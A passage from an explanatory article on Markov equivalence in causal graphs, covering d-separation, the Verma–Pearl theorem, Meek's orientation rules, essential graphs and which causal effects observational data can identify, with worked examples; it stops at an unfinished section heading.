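# Markov equivalence and the essential graph: which causal questions observational data leave open, for an AI system and about one

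## Causal graphs, conditional independence and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and an arrow from one variable to another marks a direct cause. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists use such graphs to work out what associations a set of causes would produce, and which causes could have produced the associations in their data. The second task often has no unique answer, because several graphs can imply exactly the same independences among the variables. These graphs form a Markov equivalence class, and a single diagram, the essential graph, shows which arrows they all share.

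In the smallest case, two variables X and Y always agree, and each is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A fair coin could set X, with Y copying X, or it could set Y, with X copying Y. Either way, half the records read (0, 0) and half read (1, 1), so we can't tell the two mechanisms apart however many records we collect. If someone sets X to 1 by hand, however, Y is certain to be 1 if X causes Y, but has only a one-half probability of being 1 if Y causes X, because the coin still sets Y.

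Observational data are records of variables that nobody has set. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. In the standard notation, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(X = 1) means setting X to 1.

This ambiguity affects both what an AI system can learn about the world from data and what people can learn about the system from its behaviour. However capable the system is, it cannot determine from the records of X and Y alone which mechanism produced them. A trained network is itself an arrangement of causes and effects, and its inputs and outputs may fit more than one account of what happens inside it.

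### Graphs and interventions

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, consists of variables and arrows between them, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. If an arrow runs from X to Y, X is a parent of Y. The descendants of X are the variables you can reach from X by following arrows forwards, and X is an ancestor of each of them. On the causal reading, a parent is a direct cause, but "direct" is relative to the choice of variables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that a direct cause can become indirect when a variable that mediates its influence is added.

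Pearl's *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* (2009) works with an example of five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. A distribution fits this graph if it factorises over the parents, meaning that the probability of any full set of values is the product of each variable's probability given its parents:

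$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i \mid pa_i)$$

For the pavement, that product is P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet). With four seasons and two values for every other variable, this distribution takes 17 numbers to specify instead of the 63 needed for an unrestricted one, and the reduction is due entirely to the missing arrows.

None of this is causal yet. Any distribution factorises along any ordering of its variables if one draws enough arrows, and in the two-variable case P(x) · P(y | x) and P(y) · P(x | y) are the same distribution. The causal content enters with a further assumption, that each factor describes a mechanism that stays as it is when somebody changes a different one. An intervention on X then deletes the factor for X and leaves the others alone:

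$$P(v \mid do(X=x))=\prod_{V_i \neq X} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

The formula applies to every combination of values v in which X equals x; all other combinations get probability zero. On the graph, the same operation erases the arrows into X. For example, turning the sprinkler on by hand removes the arrow from season to sprinkler. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry, but someone who has just switched it on can't infer this from the fact that it is running. The formula also gives the two answers in the coin example. If X causes Y, deleting P(x) leaves P(y | X = 1), so Y = 1 has probability one. If Y causes X, deleting P(x | y) leaves P(y), so Y = 1 has probability one half.

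Pearl sorts questions about a causal system into three kinds: seeing (what does an observed X indicate about Y?), doing (what happens to Y if somebody sets X?) and imagining (what would have happened in this particular case had X been different?). In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) use an invented drug to show how the answers can differ. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. But nearly all resistant patients show a symptom that prompts doctors to prescribe the drug, so most of the people who take it are resistant. For seeing, 74 per cent of those who took the drug survive, against 32 per cent of those who did not. For doing, 25 per cent survive if everybody must take it, and 40 per cent if nobody may.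 For imagining, about 2 per cent of the patients who went without it and died would have lived had they taken it. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data of one kind almost never suffice to answer questions of a higher kind without added assumptions.

### How a graph implies independence

X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y does not change the probability of X. In symbols, P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) wherever P(y, z) > 0. A graph implies such independences through three small arrangements of variables.

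In a chain, such as rain → wet → slippery, the two ends are associated, but anyone who knows whether the pavement is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness from the rain. In a fork, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, the ends are associated because they share a cause, and the association disappears within any one season. In a collider, where two arrows meet at the middle variable, the ends are independent but become associated once that variable is held fixed. Pearl's illustration is a graduate school that admits applicants with high grades or special musical talent. Suppose half the applicants have each attribute, independently of the other. Two thirds of the admitted students then have high grades, but all of those without musical talent do. The attributes are therefore negatively correlated among admitted students, though they are independent among applicants. Statisticians call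 this Berkson's paradox.

| Arrangement | Graph | X and Z, ignoring Y | X and Z, given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| Fork | X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| Collider | X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

The chain and the fork have identical rows, so the coin problem arises again with three variables. The collider's row is different, which is why v-structures (colliders whose two causes have no edge between them) are used to test whether two graphs are equivalent.

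For larger graphs the rule is d-separation. A path between two variables is any unbroken route along the edges that visits no variable twice, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. In the pavement graph, season d-separates rain from sprinkler because it blocks the fork, and the other path is already blocked by a collider, wet pavement, that is not in Z. Adding slipperiness to Z breaks the separation, because slipperiness is a descendant of the collider. If the pavement is slippery, it is probably wet, and ruling out rain then makes it more likely that the sprinkler was on.

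A theorem that Pearl credits to Thomas Verma and himself links the graph to the data. If Z d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that factorises over the graph. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in almost all such distributions. Geiger and Pearl's *On the Logic of Causal Models* (1988) adds that an independence follows from the graph if and only if d-separation finds it, and that the check runs in polynomial time.

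### From data back to graphs

Reasoning from data to a causal graph takes assumptions, and three of them recur throughout the subject.

The **Markov condition** is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. It is equivalent to the factorisation above. Pearl derives it from a model of mechanisms, showing that it holds whenever each variable is a function of its parents and its own disturbance, and the disturbances are independent of one another. The condition can fail if the variables overlap. For example, suppose a household's spending on rent, food and travel is unrelated, but an analyst records only two totals, rent plus food and food plus travel. The totals are correlated although neither causes the other, because both include food. The condition can also fail if a variable is measured coarsely. If an analyst records a common cause only as "high" or "low",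 its effects will usually stay correlated within each band.

Some philosophers doubt the Markov condition on principle. Nancy Cartwright has argued that it need not hold in genuinely indeterministic systems, while Daniel Hausman and James Woodward have defended it for such systems. The most persuasive argument for it in practice concerns randomised trials, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this argument from Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. When a coin flip decides who gets a drug, researchers attribute any remaining correlation between drug and recovery to the drug's effect. That inference is a special case of the Markov condition, so anyone who rejects the condition entirely needs another explanation of why trials work.

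**Faithfulness** is the converse assumption, that the data show no independences beyond those the graph implies. The standard example of its failure is two paths whose effects cancel. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2012) analyses a linear model with normally distributed noise in which X₁ affects X₃ both directly and through X₂. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃, where each a is the strength of one arrow. If a₁₂ and a₂₃ are one half and a₁₃ is minus one quarter, the sum is zero, so X₁ and X₃ are independent although an arrow joins them. They become dependent given X₂, and every other pair is dependent whether or not the third variable is given. The collider X₁ → X₂ ← X₃ implies the same pattern, so an analyst who assumes faithfulness will choose the collider and get the arrow between X₂ and X₃ backwards.

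The usual reason for ignoring exact cancellations is that they have probability zero if the arrow strengths come from a continuous distribution. But with a finite sample an analyst cannot tell a zero correlation from a very small one, and so must make the stronger assumption that every correlation the graph does not rule out exceeds some threshold. Uhler and colleagues show that the share of parameter settings that violate this assumption can be surprisingly large, even for ten variables with two neighbours each on average and a threshold of 0.01. The share grows as graphs become larger and denser.

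Faithfulness can also fail without two paths cancelling. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) discusses relations of the "exclusive or" type. Let two fair coins set X and Y, and let Z be 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing one coin doesn't help predict Z, so every pair of variables is independent, even though both coins cause Z. Some violations, unlike the cancellation above, can be detected. If the true graph is X → Y ← Z and X and Z happen to be independent given Y as well, no DAG is faithful to the distribution, so an analyst can see that something has gone wrong.

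**Causal sufficiency** is the assumption that no unmeasured variable causes two of the measured ones. A third mechanism, in which a single hidden coin sets both X and Y, violates this assumption. It produces the same records as the two coin mechanisms, but when either variable is set by hand, the other still takes each value with probability one half.

A graph that fits observational data can still lead to a bad decision, as in a clinic described in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026). The patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth and treatment B to everybody else. Patients recover under A if their age is below 0.4, and under B if it is below 0.3 (a threshold Park and Lee leave adjustable). In the clinic's records, nobody on A recovers, because they are all too old, while 37.5 per cent of the patients on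 B do. But if everybody received A, 40 per cent would recover, compared with 30 per cent if everybody received B. If age is missing from the records, the graph "treatment → recovery" fits the two remaining variables perfectly, and an analyst who trusts it will recommend B, the worse treatment.

Few real datasets come with a guarantee against this. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations inevitable in practice, since nobody can always observe every variable. In such cases, the graph may still describe the independences correctly, but its causal reading fails. Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler (2026) make the same distinction about their algorithm in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery*. The algorithm recovers the essential graph without causal sufficiency, provided that the distribution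 is Markov and faithful to some DAG over the measured variables. Causal sufficiency is needed only to interpret that DAG as the complete causal explanation.

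## When two causal graphs are Markov equivalent, and how the essential graph is built

Two DAGs over the same variables are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Checking this directly from the definition means testing d-separation for every pair of variables given every subset of the others, and the number of subsets doubles with each variable you add. You can check equivalence much more quickly by comparing the drawings of the two graphs.

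### The Verma–Pearl theorem

Erasing the arrowheads of a DAG leaves its skeleton, which shows only which variables are joined. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent exactly when their skeletons match and they contain the same v-structures. This theorem comes from *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990), and it holds because the independences determine both features.

Graphs with the same independences must have the same skeleton, because two variables are adjacent (joined by an edge) exactly when no set of other variables separates them. If two variables are adjacent, the edge between them is a path that no set can block. If X and Y are not adjacent, at least one of them, say Y, is not a descendant of the other, because the graph has no directed loops. By the Markov condition, the parents of X then separate X from Y.

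For the v-structures, suppose Y is adjacent to both X and Z, but X and Z are not adjacent to each other. By d-separation, every set that separates X from Z contains Y if Y is the middle of a chain or a fork, and excludes Y if Y is a collider, so we can again tell from the independences whether Y is a collider. For the converse, Verma and Pearl prove by induction that if two graphs have the same skeleton and v-structures, every open path in one has a matching open path in the other.

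The theorem does not require equivalent graphs to share a collider whose two causes are adjacent. If X, Y and Z are all adjacent to one another, each of the six loop-free ways of drawing the arrows makes one of them a collider. But no set separates any pair, so we cannot use independences to tell which one it is, and all six graphs are equivalent.

### Reversing one arrow at a time

The theorem can be used to decide whether two graphs are equivalent, but it doesn't show how to turn one into the other. Chickering (1995), in *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures*, found that any two equivalent graphs can be converted into each other by reversing one arrow at a time. An arrow v → w is *covered* if v and w have the same parents, apart from v itself. Chickering proves that reversing a single arrow produces an equivalent DAG exactly when that arrow is covered.

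To see why, suppose w has a parent u that v lacks. If u and v are not adjacent, then v → w ← u is a v-structure, and reversing v → w destroys it. If they are adjacent, the edge must be v → u, and the reversal creates the cycle v → u → w → v. Suppose instead that v has a parent u that w lacks. An arrow w → u would already have made a cycle in the original graph, so u and w are not adjacent, and the reversal creates a new v-structure, u → v ← w. If v and w share all their other parents, the reversal causes none of these problems.

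In the chain X → Y → Z, the arrow X → Y is covered, but Y → Z is not, because Y has a parent that Z lacks. Reversing X → Y gives the fork X ← Y → Z. The arrow Y → Z is covered in this fork, and reversing it gives X ← Y ← Z. So an arrow that cannot be reversed on its own in one graph may still point the other way elsewhere in the class. Chickering therefore defines an edge as compelled if it points the same way in every member of the class, and reversible otherwise.

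Chickering also proves that any member of the class can be turned into any other by a sequence of covered reversals, one for each edge on which the two graphs differ, and that every graph along the way belongs to the class. Any property that covered reversals leave unchanged is therefore the same for all members. Such properties include the number of free parameters and the AIC and BIC, two standard scores that reward a graph for fitting the data and penalise it for its parameters. If a program searches for the DAG with the best BIC and prints a single graph, its choice among equivalent graphs depends on the details of the search, not on the data.

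### Equal independences and equal distributions

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same independences. Distribution equivalence is stricter and requires that the two graphs can produce the same probability distributions. Auvray and Wehenkel (2002), in *On the Construction of the Inclusion Boundary Neighbourhood for Markov Equivalence*, point out that distribution equivalence implies Markov equivalence, but that the converse fails in general. Whether it holds depends on what forms the link between a variable and its parents may take.

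Squires and Uhler (2022) explain in *Causal Structure Learning* that the two relations coincide if the conditional distributions are unrestricted. The relations also coincide for two commonly used families. In the multinomial family, each variable has finitely many values and can have any conditional probability table given its parents. In the linear Gaussian family, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise.

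For multinomial variables, the chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z are equivalent because of Bayes' theorem. The chain needs the tables P(x), P(y | x) and P(z | y), and the fork needs P(y), P(x | y) and P(z | y). Since P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y), we can calculate either set from the other. No such calculation leads to the collider X → Y ← Z, whose table P(y | x, z) lets X and Z become dependent once Y is known.

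The linear Gaussian case is less obvious. Let X be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y = X + N, where N is independent noise of the same kind. Rearranging gives

$$X=\tfrac12 Y+M,\qquad M=\tfrac12(X-N).$$

M and Y are jointly normal and uncorrelated, so they are independent. The rearranged equation is therefore a valid linear Gaussian model with the arrow pointing from Y to X.

If two fair coins instead set X and N to +1 or −1, and everything else stays the same, M is still uncorrelated with Y but no longer independent of it. When Y is 2, M must be 0, but when Y is 0, M is 1 or −1. An analyst who assumes that the effect is a multiple of the cause plus independent noise can now rule out Y → X, even though the two graphs are Markov equivalent. An analyst who drops that assumption and allows any table of probabilities can't rule out either arrow.

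The Markov equivalence class limits what observational data can reveal unless we make assumptions that restrict the form of the mechanisms. Kook and Mogensen (2026) state in *Exact Graph Learning via Integer Programming* that, given the Markov condition and faithfulness alone, one can learn the graph only up to its class.

### From the class to a single diagram

The essential graph has the same skeleton as every member of the class. An edge is drawn as an arrow if all the members agree on its direction, and as a plain line if they don't. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Acyclic Digraphs* (Andersson, Madigan and Perlman, 1997) introduced the name. Verma and Pearl had called it a completed pattern, and much of the literature calls it a CPDAG, for completed partially directed acyclic graph.

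The essential graph contains every arrow that belongs to a v-structure, but it can contain other arrows too. Andersson and colleagues show this with four variables. X and Y are not adjacent and form the v-structure X → Z ← Y, and a fourth variable, W, is adjacent to all three. The three edges at W can be directed in eight ways. Three of these create a directed cycle and two more create a new v-structure, X → W ← Y, so all five are excluded from the equivalence class. The remaining three all contain W → Z, so that arrow appears in the essential graph even though it belongs to no v-structure.

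Listing every possibility works for three undecided edges, but thirty would give about a billion candidates. The practical method starts from the independences and uses rules to find the extra arrows.

### The construction, step by step

In this example, the DAG has arrows A → B, B → D, C → D and D → E. An analyst does not know this graph but knows all of its independences, without sampling error.

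The analyst first builds the skeleton by looking for a separating set for each of the ten pairs of variables. Each pair leaves three other variables, so there are eight candidate sets per pair. No set separates A and B, B and D, C and D, or D and E, so the analyst joins each of these four pairs with an undirected edge. The other six pairs have separating sets, which the next step uses.

To find the v-structures, the analyst takes each pair of non-adjacent variables with a common neighbour and checks whether that neighbour is in the pair's separating set. If it is not, it must be a collider.

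| Pair without an edge | A set that separates it | Common neighbour | Is the neighbour a collider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | the empty set | none | – |
| A and D | {B} | B | no |
| A and E | {B} | none | – |
| B and C | the empty set | D | yes |
| B and E | {D} | D | no |
| C and E | {D} | D | no |

One separating set per pair is enough, because if one leaves out the common neighbour, all of them do, as Verma and Pearl later proved in *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies Has a Causal Explanation* (1992). The only v-structure here is B → D ← C, which fixes the direction of two of the four edges.

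The last step is to see what follows from those two arrows. If E caused D, then B → D ← E would be a v-structure, because B and E are not adjacent. But the table has already shown that D is no collider between B and E. The arrow must therefore run D → E. Nothing similar applies to A and B. With A → B, there is a chain from A through B to D, and with B → A there is a fork at B, and neither direction creates a v-structure or a loop. The essential graph is

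$$A - B \rightarrow D \leftarrow C,\qquad D \rightarrow E.$$

The class has two members, the original DAG and the one in which B causes A. Chickering's criterion gives the same result. A → B is the only covered arrow in the original: B → D is not covered because C is a parent of D but not of B, C → D is not covered because B is a parent of D but not of C, and D → E is not covered because neither of D's parents is a parent of E.

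With real data, algorithms use statistical tests in place of known independences, and the first step is the most fragile. Many algorithms delete an edge as soon as a test fails to find a dependence. Kook and Mogensen simulated 300 observations of a system in which A and B both cause a third variable, C, and repeated this 50 times. When the noise terms of A and B had a correlation of 0 or 0.9, a standard algorithm usually found the right answer. At 0.9999, it usually deleted the edges from both causes to C, because A and B were so similar that once either was known, the other seemed to add no information about C. Such a mistake affects the later steps, because the algorithm uses the skeleton to find the v-structures and then uses those to place the remaining arrows.

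### Meek's orientation rules

The argument that fixed D → E is the first of four rules that Meek set out in *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (1995). Each rule directs a plain line one way when the other way would lead to a directed loop or to a v-structure that the independences exclude.

| Rule | If the graph contains | then draw | because the opposite arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
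| 1 | X → Y — Z, with X and Z not adjacent | Y → Z | makes the v-structure X → Y ← Z |
| 2 | X → Y → Z and X — Z | X → Z | closes a directed loop |
| 3 | X → Z ← Y, with X and Y not adjacent, and lines from W to X, Y and Z | W → Z | forces X → W ← Y, a new v-structure |
| 4 | X → Y → Z, with X and Z not adjacent, lines W — X and W — Z, and any edge between W and Y | W → Z | forces X → W ← Z, a new v-structure |

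Rule 3 covers the four-variable case from Andersson and colleagues. If the arrow ran Z → W, X → Z → W would require X → W to avoid a loop, and Y → Z → W would require Y → W for the same reason. X and Y would then collide at W without being adjacent.

The analyst applies the rules until none of them changes the graph. Meek proves that the first three rules are sound and complete when starting from the skeleton and v-structures of a DAG, meaning that they orient all the remaining compelled edges and no reversible ones. The result is the essential graph.

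Rule 4 is needed only when we add outside knowledge, such as the order in which events happened. Suppose X, Y, Z and W form a square of plain lines, in that order, with a diagonal line between Y and W. X and Z are not adjacent. The graph has no v-structures, so the first three rules orient no lines at first. If we learn that X causes Y, rule 1 gives Y → Z. The first three rules can then orient nothing more, but rule 4 adds W → Z. This arrow must hold because if Z caused W, Y would have to cause W to avoid a loop, and X would have to cause W for the same reason. X and Z would then form a v-structure at W, but the graph has none.

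Rule 4 is needed only when there is outside knowledge. Meek shows that once the first three rules have run on a graph's v-structures, an arrow X → Y next to a line Y — W always comes with an arrow X → W. Rule 4 requires a plain line between W and X, so the edge between W and Y can't be a line. If that edge is Y → W, rule 2 has already drawn X → W. If it is W → Y, rule 2 has already drawn W → Z.

With outside knowledge included, the four rules together are complete. The resulting graph usually has more arrows than the essential graph, and papers such as *Do we become wiser with time?* (2023) call it a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph (MPDAG) to distinguish the two.

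Rule 4 also helps extract a single DAG from an essential graph. One directs any plain line either way, applies the four rules, and repeats until no plain lines remain. Each arbitrary choice acts like outside knowledge. Verma and Pearl's 1992 algorithm worked much like this, but it kept a record of its choices in case one led to a dead end. They conjectured from trials that none ever would, and Meek's completeness theorem proved the conjecture.

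### What an essential graph can look like

Andersson and colleagues prove that a graph whose edges are arrows or lines is the essential graph of some Markov equivalence class if and only if it meets four conditions.

- No route that returns to its starting point contains an arrow, if one may cross lines in either direction but arrows only forwards.
- If one erases the arrows, every loop of four or more lines has a shortcut, meaning a line between two variables that are not neighbours on the loop.
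- The arrangement X → Y — Z never occurs with X and Z not adjacent.
- Every arrow is part of a v-structure or is an arrow that rule 1, 2 or 3 would draw.

The second condition excludes, for instance, a square of lines with no diagonal. If we direct its edges without making a loop, some variable in the square must come last in the causal order. Its two neighbours in the square, which are not adjacent, then both point into it and form a v-structure. The third condition holds because rule 1 would have directed the line.

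The fourth condition, which Andersson and colleagues call strong protection, requires a reason for each arrow's direction in the arrow's immediate surroundings. Flesch and Lucas, in *Markov Equivalence in Bayesian Networks*, list the possible reasons: reversing the arrow would destroy a v-structure, create one, or close a loop. A lone arrow X → Y fails this condition because, as in the coin problem, no independence can determine the edge's direction when there are only two variables.

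Andersson and colleagues also conclude, more generally, that if a DAG has no v-structures, its essential graph has no arrows. The independences then give no causal direction, however many variables an analyst measures. If every arrow of a DAG is protected, the DAG is its own essential graph and the only member of its equivalence class.

Someone who already has a DAG can also use strong protection to find quickly which of its arrows observational data could support. They replace every arrow that isn't strongly protected with a line, and repeat until nothing changes. In the five-variable example, A → B becomes a line in the first round. B → D and C → D remain arrows because they form a v-structure, and D → E remains an arrow because B → D points into D.

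### How not to read a plain line

The line A — B means that some DAGs in the class contain A → B and others contain B → A. It does not represent a feedback loop between the two variables, because each DAG in the class has the influence running in only one direction.

A plain line does not stand for a hidden common cause either. Such a cause may exist, as in the third coin mechanism, where an unseen coin sets both variables, but the essential graph has no symbol for it because every member of the equivalence class is a DAG over the measured variables. Verma and Pearl introduced a two-headed arrow for hidden causes, and the partial ancestral graph (PAG) has its own marks for them.

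Sometimes a hidden cause makes the construction fail instead. Suppose that among four variables, the empty set separates W from Y, W from Z and X from Z, while no set separates any other pair. The skeleton is then W — X — Y — Z. X must be a collider between W and Y because the set that separates them does not contain X, and Y must be a collider between X and Z for the same reason. The edge between X and Y would have to point both ways, so Verma and Pearl's 1992 algorithm stops and reports that no DAG fits. Exactly this pattern of separations arises, however, if an unmeasured variable causes both X and Y and the only other arrows are W → X and Z → Y.

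It is also a mistake to treat the lines as separate choices, because the direction of one can constrain another. The two lines in X — Y — Z can be directed in four ways, but only three are in the class, because X → Y ← Z is a v-structure. If we learn that X causes Y, we can infer by rule 1 that Y causes Z. X → Y holds in only one of the three members, so counting members does not make it as likely as X ← Y. Andersson and colleagues show that directions constrain one another within a group of lines, but not between groups connected only by arrows. Any permitted way of directing one such group can be combined with any permitted way of directing the other.

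## Which causal claims an essential graph settles

The two members of the five-variable class, A — B → D ← C with D → E, differ only in the direction of the edge between A and B. That direction matters to someone who plans to change E by changing A, but not to someone who plans to change E by changing D.

Given the Markov condition, faithfulness and causal sufficiency, observational data settle a causal claim exactly when the claim has the same truth value in every member of the Markov equivalence class. The true graph is a member, so a claim that holds in every member holds in the true graph. If a claim is true in one member and false in another, both members can produce exactly the same data when the mechanisms can take any form or are linear Gaussian. A method that uses only the data must then give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one.

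The most direct way to apply this rule is to list every member of the class and check the claim in each. *Efficient Enumeration of Markov Equivalent DAGs* (Wienöbst, Luttermann and colleagues) gives an algorithm that gets from one member to the next in time proportional to the number of variables and edges. But some classes have exponentially many members, so tests that work on the essential graph itself are useful.

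### Causes and non-causes

Claims about direct causes are the easiest: an arrow or a missing edge settles them, and a plain line leaves them open.

X causes Y at some remove if a path of arrows leads from X to Y. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Local Method for Identifying Causal Relations under Markov Equivalence*, call X a definite cause of Y if every member has such a path, a definite non-cause if no member has one, and a possible cause otherwise. If the essential graph itself has a path of arrows from X to Y, X is clearly a definite cause. But X can be a definite cause without one. In their example, the essential graph contains these two routes from smoking to dyspnoea (shortness of breath):

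- smoking — lung cancer → either lung cancer or tuberculosis → dyspnoea
- smoking — bronchitis → dyspnoea

Each route starts with an undirected edge, so neither is certain to run from smoking to dyspnoea. But lung cancer and bronchitis are not adjacent, so if both caused smoking, they would form a v-structure that the essential graph excludes. Smoking therefore causes at least one of them, and through it dyspnoea, in every DAG in the equivalence class.

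The general test uses the paths from X to Y that have no arrow pointing back towards X and no shortcut (an edge between two variables that are not neighbours on the path). Fang and colleagues prove that X is a definite cause of Y exactly when X has an arrow to one of the variables that come immediately after it on these paths, or when two of those variables are not adjacent. In the five-variable example, the only such path from A to E goes through B, and the edge between A and B is a plain line, so A is only a possible cause of E.

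X is a definite non-cause of Y if every path from X to Y has an arrow pointing back towards X. This holds exactly when X and Y are independent given X's parents in the essential graph. For example, C has no parents and is independent of B, so C does not cause B in either member of the equivalence class.

"X does not cause Y" is a stronger claim than "changing X does not change the average of Y". If Y is X multiplied by independent noise with mean zero, X affects how widely Y varies but not its average. Fang and colleagues point out that the two claims are equivalent in linear Gaussian models if faithfulness holds.

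### The size of an effect

The total effect of X on Y is the change in the average of Y when someone raises X by one unit, counting every directed path from X to Y. To put numbers on the example, we can assume a linear Gaussian model in which every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, with coefficients of 0.5 for the edge between A and B, 0.6 for B → D, 0.2 for C → D and 0.5 for D → E. The coefficient between A and B is the same whichever way the edge points, because for two standardised variables it is their correlation. The effect along a directed path is the product of the coefficients on its arrows.

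| Quantity | If A → B | If B → A |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of B on E | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Effect of C on E | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Effect of A on E | 0.15 | 0 |
| Effect of A on B | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlation of A and E | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The data settle the effect of B on E, even though B has an undirected edge, but not the effect of A on E. The correlation between A and E is the same in both members of the equivalence class, but in one it comes from A's influence on E and in the other from B, which causes both.

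We can tell which effects are settled without calculating them. The total effect of X on Y is identifiable if the distribution of Y under do(X = x) is uniquely determined by any observational distribution that fits the graph. A path from X to Y in an essential graph is possibly causal if none of its arrows points back towards X. Perković (2019), in *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*, proved that the effect is identifiable if and only if no possibly causal path from X to Y starts with a plain line. The effect of B on E is identifiable because the only possibly causal path, B → D → E, starts with an arrow. The effect of A on E is not, because the path A — B → D → E starts with a line.

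Plain lines further along the path don't prevent the data from determining the effect. If the graph contains X → V — W, then X must be adjacent to W, because otherwise rule 1 would have directed the line between V and W. The edge between X and W must be X → W. The data therefore determine how V and W jointly respond to X, whichever of the two causes the other. Perković's formula for the effect treats variables linked by plain lines as a single group and uses the joint probability of the group given its parents.

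When X and Y are single variables and the effect is identifiable, there is a simpler formula that adjusts for the parents of X in the essential graph (unless Y is one of them, in which case the effect is zero):

$$P(y \mid do(x))=\sum_{pa} P(y \mid x, pa)\,P(pa)$$

B has no parents in the essential graph, so P(e | do(b)) is just P(e | b).

The criterion also covers interventions on several variables at once, if we ignore any path that passes through a second variable in the set. Although the effect of setting A alone on E is unknown, setting A and B together changes E by 0.30 for each unit of B and by nothing for A, since A could affect E only through B. For effects within a subgroup, such as patients over sixty, *Identifying Conditional Causal Effects in MPDAGs* (2025) provides a complete identification algorithm.

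### Listing the possible effects

If an effect is not identifiable, the data can still narrow it to a short list of possible values. The standard method is IDA, short for "intervention calculus when the DAG is absent". Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann developed it in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) to find which genes affect a bacterium's production of vitamin B₂. They had measurements of gene activity but no experiments, and wanted to choose which genes to test in the laboratory.

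In a linear Gaussian model, the effect of X on Y is the coefficient of X in a regression of Y on X and the parents of X, or zero if Y is one of those parents. Members that give X the same parents therefore give the same effect, and IDA only needs to try each possible set of parents:

1. Estimate the essential graph from the data.
2. Choose some of the variables that share a plain line with X, and treat them as parents of X and the rest as its effects.
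3. Discard the choice if it creates a new v-structure at X.
4. Otherwise, regress Y on X and all its parents, and record the coefficient of X.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other choice.

Maathuis and colleagues prove that every choice of parents left after step 3 matches at least one member of the class, so there is no need to list the members. In the five-variable example, A can have no parents, which gives 0.15, or B as its only parent, which gives 0. B can have no parents or A as its only parent, and both choices give 0.30.

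Even a list with several values can settle something. If every value is positive, X raises Y, and the smallest absolute value is a lower bound on the size of the effect. A model from the same paper is a good illustration. X₂ causes X₁ and X₃, each with coefficient 0.8, all three have variance 1, and

$$Y=-X_1+2X_2-X_3+\text{noise}.$$

The true effect of X₂ on Y is 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.4. In the essential graph, all three variables have arrows into Y, but the edges from X₂ to X₁ and X₃ are undirected. X₂ can therefore have no parents, or either X₁ or X₃ as a parent, but not both, because that would create a v-structure. Its total effect on Y is 0.4 if it has no parents and 1.2 if it has one. The data therefore show that raising X₂ by one unit raises Y by at least 0.4, but they don't settle the exact size. Regressing Y on all three variables gives X₂ a coefficient of 2, which is the effect of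 changing X₂ while X₁ and X₃ stay fixed, not its total effect in any graph in the equivalence class.

These bounds depend on the estimated essential graph. As *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains, the true DAG is guaranteed to be among the candidates only under the method's assumptions and with unlimited data. With a finite sample, the estimated graph may not describe any equivalence class. For example, it may contain a square of undirected edges with no diagonal. IDA uses only the edges around X, so it still produces a list in that case, and the user gets no warning.

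*Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) extends the method to several simultaneous interventions. The extended method can no longer choose parents by looking only at each variable's immediate surroundings, because the choices for one variable can restrict those for another.

IDA can also list the same effect more than once. In the five-variable example, it estimates the effect of B on E from two regressions, one with A and one without. With a finite sample, these might give 0.29 and 0.31, which a reader could mistake for two different possible effects. Guo and Perković (2020), in *Minimal Enumeration of All Possible Total Effects in a Markov Equivalence Class*, simulated 100 observations from a system whose possible effects were 3, 2, 1.8 and 0. The original IDA returned five values: 2.9, 2.1, 2.2, 1.9 and 0.

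Their algorithm avoids such repeats by directing only the lines that affect the answer. It finds a shortest possibly causal path from X to Y that starts with a plain line, tries both directions for that line, and applies Meek's rules. It repeats this in each resulting graph until the effect is identifiable. In one of their examples, seven DAGs remain and X has four possible sets of parents, but there are only three different effects. Starting with the wrong line would produce four graphs instead of three. Guo and Perković prove that their list can't be shortened in general, since for any two entries there is some distribution that fits the graph and gives them different values.

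### Choosing between actions

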